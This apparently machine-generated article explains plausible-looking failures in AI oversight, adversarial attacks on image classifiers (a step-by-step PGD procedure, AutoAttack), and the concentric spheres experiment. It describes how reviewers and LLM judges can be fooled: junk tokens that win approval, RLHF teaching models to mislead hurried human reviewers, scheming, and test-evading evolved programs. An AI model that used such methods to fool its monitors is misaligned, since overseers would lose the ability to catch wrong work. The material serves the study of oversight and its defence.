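# Plausible-Looking Failures and On-Manifold Attacks in AI Oversight

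## What a plausible-looking failure is

AI oversight is the work of checking what AI systems produce before anyone relies on it. A reviewer, who may be a person or a second AI model, looks at a program, an answer or a research report and decides whether it is acceptable. A large research literature deals with inputs that cause reviewers to make mistakes. Much of it grew out of work on image classifiers, which can make absurd errors when a small amount of carefully computed noise is added to an image. Such noise almost never occurs naturally. Reviewers of AI systems also meet work that looks entirely normal but is wrong, and researchers have not settled which problem deserves more attention.

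### Two programs that should not pass

Suppose a reviewer receives a program that does not solve the task but contains a string of meaningless characters that makes an automatic grader return "correct". A programmer who opened the file would immediately see that something was wrong. This example is invented, but *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that superficial content can lead language models that grade answers against a reference solution to approve wrong answers. It also reports that retraining the graders on added examples greatly reduces the effect.

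The other program, a real one, performs a binary search, the standard way to find an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. At each step it computes the midpoint as `(low + high) / 2`. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) explains that a Java integer cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, so when the two positions add up to more than that, the sum wraps round to a negative number and the program crashes. This can happen only with arrays of roughly a billion elements or more. Bloch had written this version for Java's standard library, where the bug remained for about nine years until it broke someone's program. The computer scientist Jon Bentley had published the same mistake in a textbook, in a program he had proved correct and then tested, and nobody noticed it for two decades.

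Bloch's program is a plausible-looking failure, which is an output that is wrong or harmful but looks enough like good work that a reviewer tends to accept it.

### The reviewer as a classifier

A classifier takes an input and returns a label. An image classifier, for example, takes pixels and returns "bird" or "bicycle". A reviewer can be seen as a classifier that takes another system's output and returns "accept" or "reject", so much of the vocabulary of image research carries over. An adversarial example is an input, found by search rather than by chance, on which a classifier or reviewer gives the wrong verdict. The padded program fits that definition, but the binary search does not, because nobody went looking for it.

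*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) considers a main system that acts in the world and "helper" models that train or check it. If the main system can exploit a helper's errors, the check fails. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes a small working version, in which a language model continues short stories and a classifier is meant to reject any continuation in which a character is injured. The failure that matters is an injurious continuation that the classifier labels safe.

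The central measure is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer approves. These errors defeat the purpose of the review, whereas rejecting good work wastes time. The rate's name depends on which label a paper treats as positive. Papers that treat "correct" as positive call it the false positive rate, while the story-filter study calls the equivalent quantity the false negative rate because its classifier looks for injuries.

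### What an attacker may change

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, and almost every way of setting them produces static. Handwritten characters occupy a tiny region of the space of possible images, called the data manifold, and a few quantities such as slant and stroke thickness describe most of the variation within it. An off-manifold input is one that natural data would essentially never contain. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) give a simple example in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. In a standard collection of handwritten characters, certain background pixels never vary, so an image that changes them has zero probability, even if the character is still legible.

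Nobody can draw the manifold of computer programs, but intuitively Bloch's program lies on it and the padded one lies far off it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a harder case. An AI research agent might reveal a test to the model being tested by naming the file `scheming_test.py`, a mistake that a human researcher probably would not make. The natural data for a reviewer are whatever the reviewed system ordinarily produces, so a mistake like this can lie on the manifold and still look odd beside human work.

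Researchers distinguish four classes of attack, according to what the attacker may alter.

| Attack | What it may change | Who or what decides the true label |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded | Any part of an existing input, within a fixed numerical distance, such as 8/255 per pixel value | The original's label carries over, on the assumption that so small a change cannot alter it |
| On-manifold | Anything, provided natural data could contain the result | The natural data distribution; in practice, often a generative model trained on a single class |
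| Semantic | Meaningful properties such as colour, pose or background | Human perception, which must still find the same object |
| Unrestricted | Anything at all | People who look at each input and agree on it |

*Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) introduced the term "semantic adversarial examples" for images that may change a great deal but in which a person still sees the same object. The paper's method shifts an image's colours and leaves its brightness alone. The classes of adversarial example overlap. Under the definitions in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018), every norm-bounded example is also an unrestricted one. A colour shift can produce a natural image, such as a red car turned blue, or an unnatural one, such as a deer with violet fur.

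Researchers measure these attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempted inputs on which the attack produces a wrong verdict. Papers on defences more often report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after the attack. A common defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked inputs and regenerate them as the model changes.

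### Close, typical and unambiguous

Image research often conflates three properties of a test input: being close to an original whose label is already established, being typical of natural data, and being unambiguous, so that a careful judge has no doubt about the right label.

The distance between two inputs is a poor guide to whether they share a correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. A classifier that still labels the image a 3, as norm-bounded robustness can require, is wrong. Conversely, shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that for most images this is a large change under the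 usual distance measures. The mismatch is worse in code, where swapping `<` for `<=` can break a program, while a complete rewrite may behave identically.

Being typical is also different from being unambiguous. Song and colleagues had asked for realistic images, but *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) accepts an unrealistic image as a valid test if people can recognise what it shows. Tramèr and colleagues treat natural data as only part of what people can label, and add a "garbage" category for inputs that nobody can label. Natural photographs are sometimes ambiguous. When Brown, Carlini and colleagues assembled pictures of birds and bicycles for a contest in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), they discarded every image that their human labellers did not all agree on.

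A plausible-looking failure has to be typical, or nearly so, to get past the reviewer, but it does not have to be close to any particular example. It also has to be wrong by the standard of a careful judge; otherwise there is only a difference of opinion.

An AI's answer usually has no clean original, because the system composes it in reply to a question. A norm-bounded guarantee covers the neighbourhood of an input that somebody has already labelled, so it usually does not apply to such an answer. Gilmer and colleagues came to a similar view from computer security. Spammers and malware authors can build what they send from scratch, and the paper reports no compelling real case in which an attacker needed a change that people could not distinguish from the original. Of the situations the paper lists, the closest to a reviewer's is the "non-suspicious input", which is any input that a person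 would take for a real one.

Even when a reference answer exists, an output can differ from it without being wrong. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, includes the developers' own fixes. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that on average 29.6% of AI-written patches that had passed the benchmark's tests behaved differently from the reference fix in at least one generated test. The paper calls these patches "suspicious" but does not claim that all of them are wrong, since two different behaviours can both be acceptable.

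### Who knows the right answer

Image researchers rely on people to determine the correct label for an image. Song and colleagues showed each generated image to five paid workers and used the majority vote as the label. In a trial on ordinary handwritten digits, the majority vote matched the known label 99.6% of the time. Brown and colleagues proposed a contest with a stricter rule, under which an attack wins only if every judge agrees on what the picture shows. Both designs work because people are very good at identifying what an image shows, such as a bird or a bicycle.

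In oversight, the person may be the one being tested. Gilmer and colleagues note that human defenders are fallible too, and that even small perturbations can fool people who are short of time. If a hurried reviewer approves a wrong program, asking the same reviewer whether it was correct won't reveal the error, so the program's correctness has to be established independently of that reviewer.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measure three things separately: whether an output is correct, whether a human reviewer approves it, and what score it gets from the automatic signal used in training. In their programming task, a program was correct if it passed all of a problem's unit tests, which averaged 34 per problem and which people had written without a time limit. Reviewers had ten minutes per program. The training signal used only the two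 simplest tests. These separate measures make it possible to count plausible-looking failures, which are incorrect outputs that the reviewer approves.

None of the independent sources of truth is perfect. Tests miss some errors. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 AI-written patches in which 12.75% were incorrect but still passed the test suite. Expert judgement is expensive and increasingly involves AI. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a study of AI code reviewers by Shen, Zhang and Wang, language-model agents applied written labelling rules to 90 patches, each author then checked 30, and the first author ruled on every proposed change. Proof is the strongest of the three, but it covers only the statement that was proved. For example, Bentley's midpoint step is correct for ordinary whole numbers but breaks for the fixed-size integers that computers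 use.

One way around the difficulty is to choose tasks whose answers don't depend on anyone's opinion. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) uses benchmarks chosen in advance to determine whether an AI-proposed fix works. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the remaining tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of their examples is assessing what a body of safety experiments implies about a future model. Nobody can directly measure the false acceptance rate on such tasks.

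### Where failures come from

Some failures are deliberate. The attacker may be an outsider, such as a malware author, or the AI system itself if it is scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

Others involve no intent to deceive and come from training that rewards approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to score well on human ratings or on a reward model, a separate model trained to predict human approval. An output that gets undeserved approval receives the same reward as a good one. FAR.AI observes that the "adversary" in such a case may simply be gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights.

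The essay *Deceptive failures short of full catastrophe* calls these camouflage failures, and describes an experiment in which the adversary was mindless. The researcher, Ofria, was evolving small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from copying faster. He paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted any mutant that copied faster than its parent. Rates held steady for a while, then climbed again. The programs had evolved not to copy when given the test environment's fixed inputs, so they passed. When Ofria randomised the inputs, some programs evolved to perform the speed-raising tasks only part of the time, so some of them passed the test even though they could copy faster outside it.

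Some plausible-looking failures are ordinary rare errors. Nobody chose Bloch's bug, and no training process rewarded it. It lasted because arrays large enough to expose it were unthinkable when Bentley wrote his book. But ordinary review still selects for such errors a little, because the mistakes left after a competent reviewer removes the visible ones are disproportionately hard to see.

### Three claims to test

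The thesis that natural-looking failures matter more than strange inputs contains three claims, and the evidence need not treat them alike.

One claim is that plausible-looking failures are more common than off-manifold ones among the wrong outputs that reach reviewers. Testing it requires collecting outputs that nobody has attacked and sorting the wrong ones into these two types. Attack success rates don't measure this frequency. They measure how often a search finds an error, and a search can succeed every time on inputs that would never otherwise occur.

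Another is that the same reviewer accepts plausible-looking failures more often than strange ones. Whether this is true could easily differ between people and models, since a string of junk characters may get past an automatic grader but fool no programmer. Plausible-looking failures are not always hard to catch, either. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), the language model Claude reviewed code written by a model of its own family and caught all five textbook boundary bugs on every run, including one in the loop of a binary search. On bugs that required knowledge of the program's subject matter, its detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%. For one interpolation function, Claude raised a concern about sorting in all five runs, but missed the actual fault and declared the code correct each time. Bowkis and colleagues add that reviewers may also struggle with errors unlike those people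 make.

The remaining claim is that more optimisation pressure, meaning stronger selection or training for a reviewer's approval, produces more plausible-looking failures. Bowkis and colleagues expect this because they think training against human judgement leaves mostly the mistakes that people are least likely to catch. Wen and colleagues saw a similar effect. After RLHF, some wrong programs passed every test that the human reviewers wrote for them, while wrong programs from the model before RLHF typically failed the first test. But more pressure does not always make failures look plausible. The same paper cites an earlier summarising model that was trained against an automatic score and ended up writing barely readable text. The effect of pressure may depend on where the reviewer's weak spots lie and how far training lets a system drift from ordinary output.

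## Norm-bounded attacks on image classifiers

Researchers have studied norm-bounded attacks far more than any other kind. Most of the standard results come from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers. The usual bound lets an attacker change each number by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 3%, which is enough to defeat an ordinary network completely. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a network that labelled 94.78% of clean test images correctly but 0% of attacked ones.

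### How the attack works

A network's loss measures how badly its output fits the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is close to zero when the network is confidently right and grows without limit as p approaches zero. An attacker who can see the network's weights therefore looks for the noise δ that makes the loss as large as possible:

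```
maximise  L(f(x + δ), y)   subject to  |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every i
```

Here x is the image, y its label, f the network and L the loss. The limit applies to the ℓ∞ norm of δ, which is the largest change in any single value. The permitted images fill a small cube around the original.

No formula gives the best δ, so attackers search for it. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which works as follows.

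1. Add random noise to the image, within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. For each value, its sign tells the attacker whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step, such as 2/255, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has strayed more than 8/255 from the original back to the limit, and keep every value within the valid range of brightness. This is the projection.
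5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

Projected gradient descent increases the loss, so it is "descent" only on the negative loss. With a bound of 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pixel value of 100 can end anywhere between 92 and 108. Four steps of 2 in the same direction would take it from 100 to one of those limits. Further steps are still useful because the best direction for one pixel depends on how the others have changed.

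### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the same search inside the training of the network. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, give the standard formulation, in which θ stands for the network's weights:

```
minimise over θ:   Σᵢ  max over permitted δ of  L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)
```

The attacker solves the inner maximization separately for each training image, while the developer solves the outer minimization, seeking weights that keep the loss low even on the worst permitted version of each image. In practice, a training program runs PGD against the current weights, updates the weights on the resulting images, then repeats the attack, since the old noise may not work against the new weights. Ten PGD steps per image are common. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits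 via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training step takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so training a network against it does not prove that a better search would fail. Certified defences provide such proofs, but Huang and colleagues say these defences often slow the classifier considerably or resist actual attacks less well than adversarial training does.

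### Why 8/255, and what AutoAttack added

The 8/255 limit is a convention, and no theorem singles it out. It is small enough that researchers could assume an image's correct label would not change, and large enough to ruin an undefended network's accuracy. Once several groups had used it, their results were comparable. The convention was firm by 2020. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) retested 28 non-random CIFAR-10 networks under the ℓ∞ limit, 25 at exactly 8/255 and three at 0.031, which is nearly the same.

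Robust accuracy scores measured under the same perturbation limit are not comparable if each group chooses its own attack. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist within the limit, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack makes a defence look more robust than it is.

Croce and Hein traced many inflated scores to two faults in ordinary PGD. One is the fixed step size, which leaves the search stuck at a mediocre solution however many steps it takes. The other is its use of cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, but it moves the network's confidence so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. In the retests, a network by Atzmon and colleagues had an apparent robust accuracy of 79.67% under a cross-entropy attack, but other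 attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. Two are versions of PGD that automatically halve the step size when progress stalls and restart from the best point so far. One of these uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that doesn't change when the network's outputs are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the network's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so a defence that only flattens gradients cannot stop it.

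AutoAttack produced a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of 49 non-random defences, tested on CIFAR-10 and other datasets. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 defences and 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 defence's robust accuracy fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and RobustBench, the field's public leaderboard, adopted it for its rankings. RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness when classifying images, because attacks tailored to each defence often break them.

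### From 44% to 75%

AutoAttack makes it possible to put networks from different years on one scale. The table gives figures for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Madry and colleagues, retested by Croce and Hein | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues, retested by Croce and Hein | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 93.27% | 71.07% |
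| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Madry and colleagues had reported 47.04%, so their network lost only three points on retesting, whereas many later defences failed. Much of the later improvement came from more training data. Carmon and colleagues used extra images, and later groups generated them with diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million samples.

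The highest score came a few months later from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which adds a filter to a trained network without retraining it. The filter replaces internal values that are close to their training-data average with that average, removing small variations that an attack could exploit. This raised the leading CIFAR-10 score from 73.71% to 75.28%. The filter also passes no gradient in the region it flattens, so some of the improvement may come from making the attack's search harder. AutoAttack's random search partly guards against this, but an attack designed for the filter would be a stronger check.

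Later work has not clearly beaten the record. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 98 RobustBench networks for this setting, published between 2018 and 2024, and the 75.28% network was still the most robust. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported the best result from 2025, 74.97%, using a different architecture with a much better clean accuracy of 95.76%. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) reported 74.32% for a network that adds random noise to each image and then smooths it, but the figure fell to 73.00% when the attack averaged over the randomness.

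More computing power alone looks like a poor way to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on datasets of varying size and quality, then extrapolated from curves fitted to the results. The curves level off at about 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

Robustness also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel found that the 98 networks averaged 12 percentage points below the best ordinary classifier on clean CIFAR-10 images. Much of that difference is due to architecture, but the average gap was still 7.6 points against ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The 75.28% network was 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier. A developer who uses such a network as a reviewer accepts more mistakes on ordinary inputs in exchange for resistance to attacks that may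 not happen.

### Images that no longer match their labels

The predicted ceiling of 90% raised the possibility that no one could correctly classify some attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 images, out of 10,000, that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack, including about 630 that it gets wrong without any noise. Three members of the research team labelled every attacked image and marked their confidence as low or high, and GPT-4 did the same task. The three people then labelled the clean originals.

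People were on average 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals, and every participant's accuracy dropped by at least 21%. The paper estimates human accuracy over the whole test set at 90.46%, assuming that people would correctly label the 7,371 images that the network had got right. This estimate implies that the three people labelled about 64% of the difficult images correctly. GPT-4 labelled 44.12% of them correctly.

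The team then counted an image as still valid for its original label if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. Some showed no recognisable object. Others, 39% of the invalid images, were deceptive because the noise had produced a visible object of the wrong class, and most participants made the same mistake as the network.

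The benchmark therefore counts some answers as errors that people would also give. Removing the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, still well below the estimated human score, which rises to 96.46%. The remaining 1,902 failures are on images whose original label still holds, so invalid labels account for little more than a quarter of the errors.

The study had only three human participants, who were neither independent nor new to the problem. It also compared them with the network on noise designed to fool the network. Nobody searched for the noise that would most confuse the participants, so their 90.46% is not a robust accuracy in the same sense as the network's 73.71%.

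### When the right answer changes

If noise within the limit can change what an image shows, and so its true label, a classifier can also fail by keeping its answer. Tramèr and colleagues call inputs that exploit this "invariance-based adversarial examples". An ordinary attack changes the classifier's answer without changing the true label.

An invariance attack changes an image's correct label without changing the classifier's answer. In one example, a 20-pixel change turned a handwritten 3 into a 5. The better a developer has trained a classifier to ignore changes of that size, the more reliably it still answers 3, which is now wrong. Tramèr and colleagues found that defences against ordinary adversarial noise make classifiers more vulnerable to invariance attacks.

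A norm limit can be too large for any classifier to be robust on every digit. Suppose the pixel values of a handwritten digit run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the attacker can change each by up to 0.5. The attacker can then turn every digit into the same uniform grey square. A classifier robust on both 3s and 5s would have to call that square both a 3 and a 5, which is impossible. The usual limit for handwritten digits is 0.3, which prevents this but does not guarantee that every permitted change preserves the digit. Croce and Hein mention a network with a mathematical proof of at least 93.32% robust accuracy at this limit. The proof shows that the network's answer stays the same throughout the permitted region around the digits counted in that figure. It does not show that the answer should stay the same, which depends on how people would judge the changed images.

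On each of the roughly 280 deceptive CIFAR-10 images, the network changed its answer along with most of the people who saw the image. The benchmark scored these changes as failures, so a network could get a perfect score only by keeping the original label for images in which most people now saw something else.

### Does bounded noise sway people?

People are much harder to fool with small noise than ordinary networks are, but they are not immune. Results vary with how long people see the image and which network the attacker used to make the noise.

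Bartoldson and colleagues describe earlier work by Elsayed and colleagues (2018), who generated noise using networks without adversarial training. The noise misled people only when they had limited time to classify the image. This fits Gilmer and colleagues' warning about hurried reviewers and suggests that a second look is a fairly good defence against this kind of noise.

Extra viewing time helps people less when the noise comes from a robust network. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found that small perturbations to high-resolution photographs could mislead people, and did so more easily when the attacked network had been adversarially trained. Bartoldson and colleagues saw a similar effect in their images, some of which remained unrecognisable however long people looked. They also cite Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) among the studies in which adversarial images influenced human judgement.

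A plausible explanation is that adversarial training removes the errors that depend on patterns people cannot see. To fool the network, an attacker then has to alter features that people also use, such as the outline of an animal. The network makes fewer errors, but people are more likely to make the remaining ones too.

### The case for the benchmark

Most criticisms of the 8/255 test concern what it leaves out. For instance, the limit does not cover recolouring, which defeats norm-robust networks while leaving the object obvious to people. Later experiments also found that the noise itself usually moves an image off the data manifold. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object to choosing any single limit. They measured robustness over a range of limits and found that the rankings of defences were unstable. Under the Euclidean norm, which measures total change,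 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places as the limit varied.

The test nevertheless has advantages that are hard to match with broader ones. Its rule is exact, so anyone can check by subtraction whether an attacked image is within 8/255 of the original, whereas a contest with unrestricted images needs people to judge each entry. It is also easy to run, because AutoAttack needs no human labellers and no tuning for each defence. This allowed Croce and Hein to expose dozens of exaggerated results in one paper. The scores also seem to be reasonably tight. Scionis and colleagues compared AutoAttack with a large pool of newer attacks on 13 held-out networks, and for ℓ∞ noise it achieved more than 98% of the effect of the whole pool on every network.

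The test is best understood as a minimum requirement, because passing it would be only weak evidence of safety. Failing it is good evidence of a defect, since people can still label most of the images within the limit, and a classifier whose answers change there is unlikely to be reliable against an attacker with more freedom. Salvatore and colleagues therefore describe adversarial examples as a warm-up problem for alignment. After more than a decade of work, the best networks still fail on a quarter of the test images.

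### What this robustness buys a reviewer

Robustness to norm-bounded attacks helps a model reviewer most when an attacker starts from something the reviewer already handles correctly. For example, a filter might have to recognise banned pictures after someone has added faint noise to them. An ordinary network could miss every altered copy, while one with 75% robust accuracy would catch about three in four, even if the attacker knew its weights. An attacker with several pictures to choose from would still get one through fairly soon.

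The benefit shrinks when the attacker can build an input from scratch. Salvatore and colleagues started from random static and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the accepted images varied in an estimated 3,060 or so of 3,072 possible independent directions by one measure, compared with about 10 for natural photographs of a single class. The images the network classified as cats therefore included an enormous range that no person would call cats.

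Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had smaller accepted regions, so adversarial training helps beyond the 8/255 limit. But even the most robust networks confidently accepted a vast number of images that people would reject. In oversight, a norm-robust reviewer could likewise approve outputs that look like nonsense if something searched for them.

A human reviewer benefits less directly from a more robust model. Given time, people can already recognize images despite most of the noise that fools an ordinary network, so they can often catch what a model reviewer has missed. Making the model more robust reduces the number of these misses, but it may also make the remaining ones harder for a person to catch. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, the deceptive images made up about 11% of the network's errors, and a person asked for a second opinion on those images would usually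 have confirmed the error.

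## The concentric spheres experiment

Noise within 8/255 usually moves an image off the data manifold, so a defender can argue that the network fails only on inputs it was never meant to handle. This argument is hard to test on photographs because nobody can say exactly which images are natural. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) introduces a task whose data manifold is known exactly. This paper is separate from Gilmer's *Motivating the Rules of the Game*.

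### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space. Half of the points are spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1, and half over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier must predict which sphere a point is on, and anyone can check the answer by computing the point's distance from the centre.

The main network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and trained on 50 million different points. It then made no mistakes on 10 million new random points from each sphere.

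Next they attacked it with projected gradient descent, changing only the projection step. After each step, this version rescales the whole point to return it to the sphere it started on, instead of enforcing a pixel limit. The point can move any distance along the sphere. The search stops at the first wrong answer when looking for a nearby error, but runs for all 1,000 steps when looking for the worst one.

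Every point the search reaches is on the correct sphere, so its label cannot have changed. It is also as probable as any other point on that sphere, so the random test could have drawn it. Any misclassified point the search finds is therefore a legitimate input, and a filter for strange inputs would have nothing to detect.

The search found errors on the inner sphere at a mean distance of 0.18 from random starting points, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. The search may not find the nearest error, so the true mean distance to the nearest error may be smaller than 0.18.

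Some errors covered long stretches of the outer sphere. The team took a slice through the centre along two directions that the worst-case search had found, and the network misclassified the entire circle where the slice met the outer sphere. On a random slice, the network's decision boundary ran almost exactly midway between the circles where the slice met the inner and outer spheres. The misclassified regions occupy so little of the 500-dimensional surface that none of 20 million random points landed in them.

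### Why a rare error can be close to everything

Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit on how far away errors can be. Let μ be the classifier's error rate on the inner sphere, n the number of dimensions and d the mean distance from a random point to the nearest error. Up to a constant factor, every classifier with an error rate of at most one half obeys

```
d  ≤  Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n
```

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which a fraction μ of a bell curve's area lies. For μ = 1%, it is 2.33.

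The proof uses an older theorem in geometry to show that errors covering 1% of the sphere are as far as possible from everything else when they form one round cap at a pole. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, this cap begins at a height of 0.98 above the plane of the equator, and most of the surface is far from it.

In 500 dimensions, almost all of the sphere's surface is close to the equator. A random point's height above or below it has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045. A cap that covers 1% of the surface therefore extends down to a height of about 0.10 (2.33 × 0.045). If the errors fill this cap, a typical point near the equator is only about 0.10 from an error. Any other arrangement of errors covering the same area would put points closer to an error on average.

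| Error rate at n = 500 | Largest mean distance to an error, by the formula |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 |
| 1 in 600,000 | 0.21 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.27 |

Doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.20 therefore requires cutting the error rate by a factor of about 6,000. The formula is an approximation, but it closely matched the distances the team measured to actual caps by sampling a million points.

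The team also trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight hidden layers and 29 million parameters. In every network whose error rate was high enough to measure, the errors were about as far away as the formula allows. The errors were further away only in networks with lower error rates, regardless of design.

Geometry alone does not fully explain how close the main network's errors were. The network made no errors in ten million tests on the inner sphere, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 in 10 million. At that rate the formula allows a mean distance of 0.22, and a lower rate would allow a larger distance. The search found errors at a mean distance of 0.18.

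### What 20 million clean checks establish

If a classifier's true error rate is p, the chance that N independent random checks find no error is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/N. Zero errors in 20 million checks therefore puts a 95% upper bound of about 1.5 in 10 million on the error rate.

That result is excellent for a network that will only ever receive random points, because it should make no more than about 15 mistakes on average per 100 million points. But the test doesn't show where the mistakes are or how easily someone could find one. A search of at most 1,000 steps from each starting point found mistakes, although 20 million random draws had found none.

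The same arithmetic applies when experts spot-check a reviewer by re-examining a random sample of the outputs the reviewer has approved. If they find nothing wrong in a sample of 300, up to 1% of the approved outputs could still be wrong. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 600,000 would take 1.8 million clean checks, far more than people could do by hand.

The estimate's main weakness is that it holds only while the outputs keep coming from the same source in the same way, and a larger sample would not fix this. An AI system that adjusts its outputs until the reviewer approves, as happens in training against a reward model, is carrying out a search, and that search may lead to outputs from a region the audit never sampled.

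How much such rare errors matter depends on how well the search for them is guided. Random sampling is inefficient. At an error rate of 1.5 in 10 million, a million random points would contain an error only about 14% of the time. The attack on the spheres was much more efficient because it used gradients, which show at each step how to change the input to increase the network's error. Nobody can compute the gradient of a human reviewer, so a search against a person has to learn from the person's verdicts or from a model trained to predict them.

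Developers can run the same kind of directed search against a model reviewer before they rely on it. In the spheres experiment, each error the search finds can be confirmed by measuring the point's distance from the center. Confirming an error in a research report is harder, and may be the hardest part of the process.

### Classifiers that escape the bound

When the team trained the same kind of network in 10 to 90 dimensions, the attack eventually found no errors from 100 starting points. At 100 dimensions, it found errors at a mean distance of about 0.7. Nearby errors therefore seem to be a feature of high dimensions on this task, although a failed search does not prove that no errors exist.

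The theorem also does not constrain a classifier that makes no errors, and such classifiers exist. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2019) points out that a rule comparing a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 classifies every point on either sphere correctly. The rule stays correct if an attacker moves the point by less than 0.15, even off the sphere.

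Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network that could learn this rule. Its hidden units square their inputs, so it computes a weighted sum of squared coordinates along 500 rotated axes, with one weight per axis. It classifies a point as outer if the sum exceeds 1. The network classifies every point correctly exactly when all the weights lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. With an unlimited supply of training points, all 500 weights ended up in that range.

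With only a million training points, at least 325 of the weights fell outside the required range, yet the network's estimated error rate was no higher than 1 in 100 billion. A random point is spread over all 500 axes, so weights that are too high cancel weights that are too low, and the total is still right. An attacker moves the point towards the axes with bad weights, so their errors no longer cancel.

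Ordinary training can even create this problem. In another run, the team started the network with perfect weights and continued training. Its average loss on test data kept falling, but within 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. Training lowered the average loss by making the network more confident on typical points, but this made it less accurate on rare ones.

Similarly, a reviewer could have an excellent record because the flaws in its criteria happen to cancel out on ordinary work. It might also ignore most of its input. The team estimated that a classifier in 2,000 dimensions could ignore 62% of the coordinates and still make only one error in 100 trillion.

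### Does the bound hold for real images?

The limit on random checks applies to any reviewer and doesn't depend on the geometry of the data. The theorem is less general because it assumes data are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, and real data are not.

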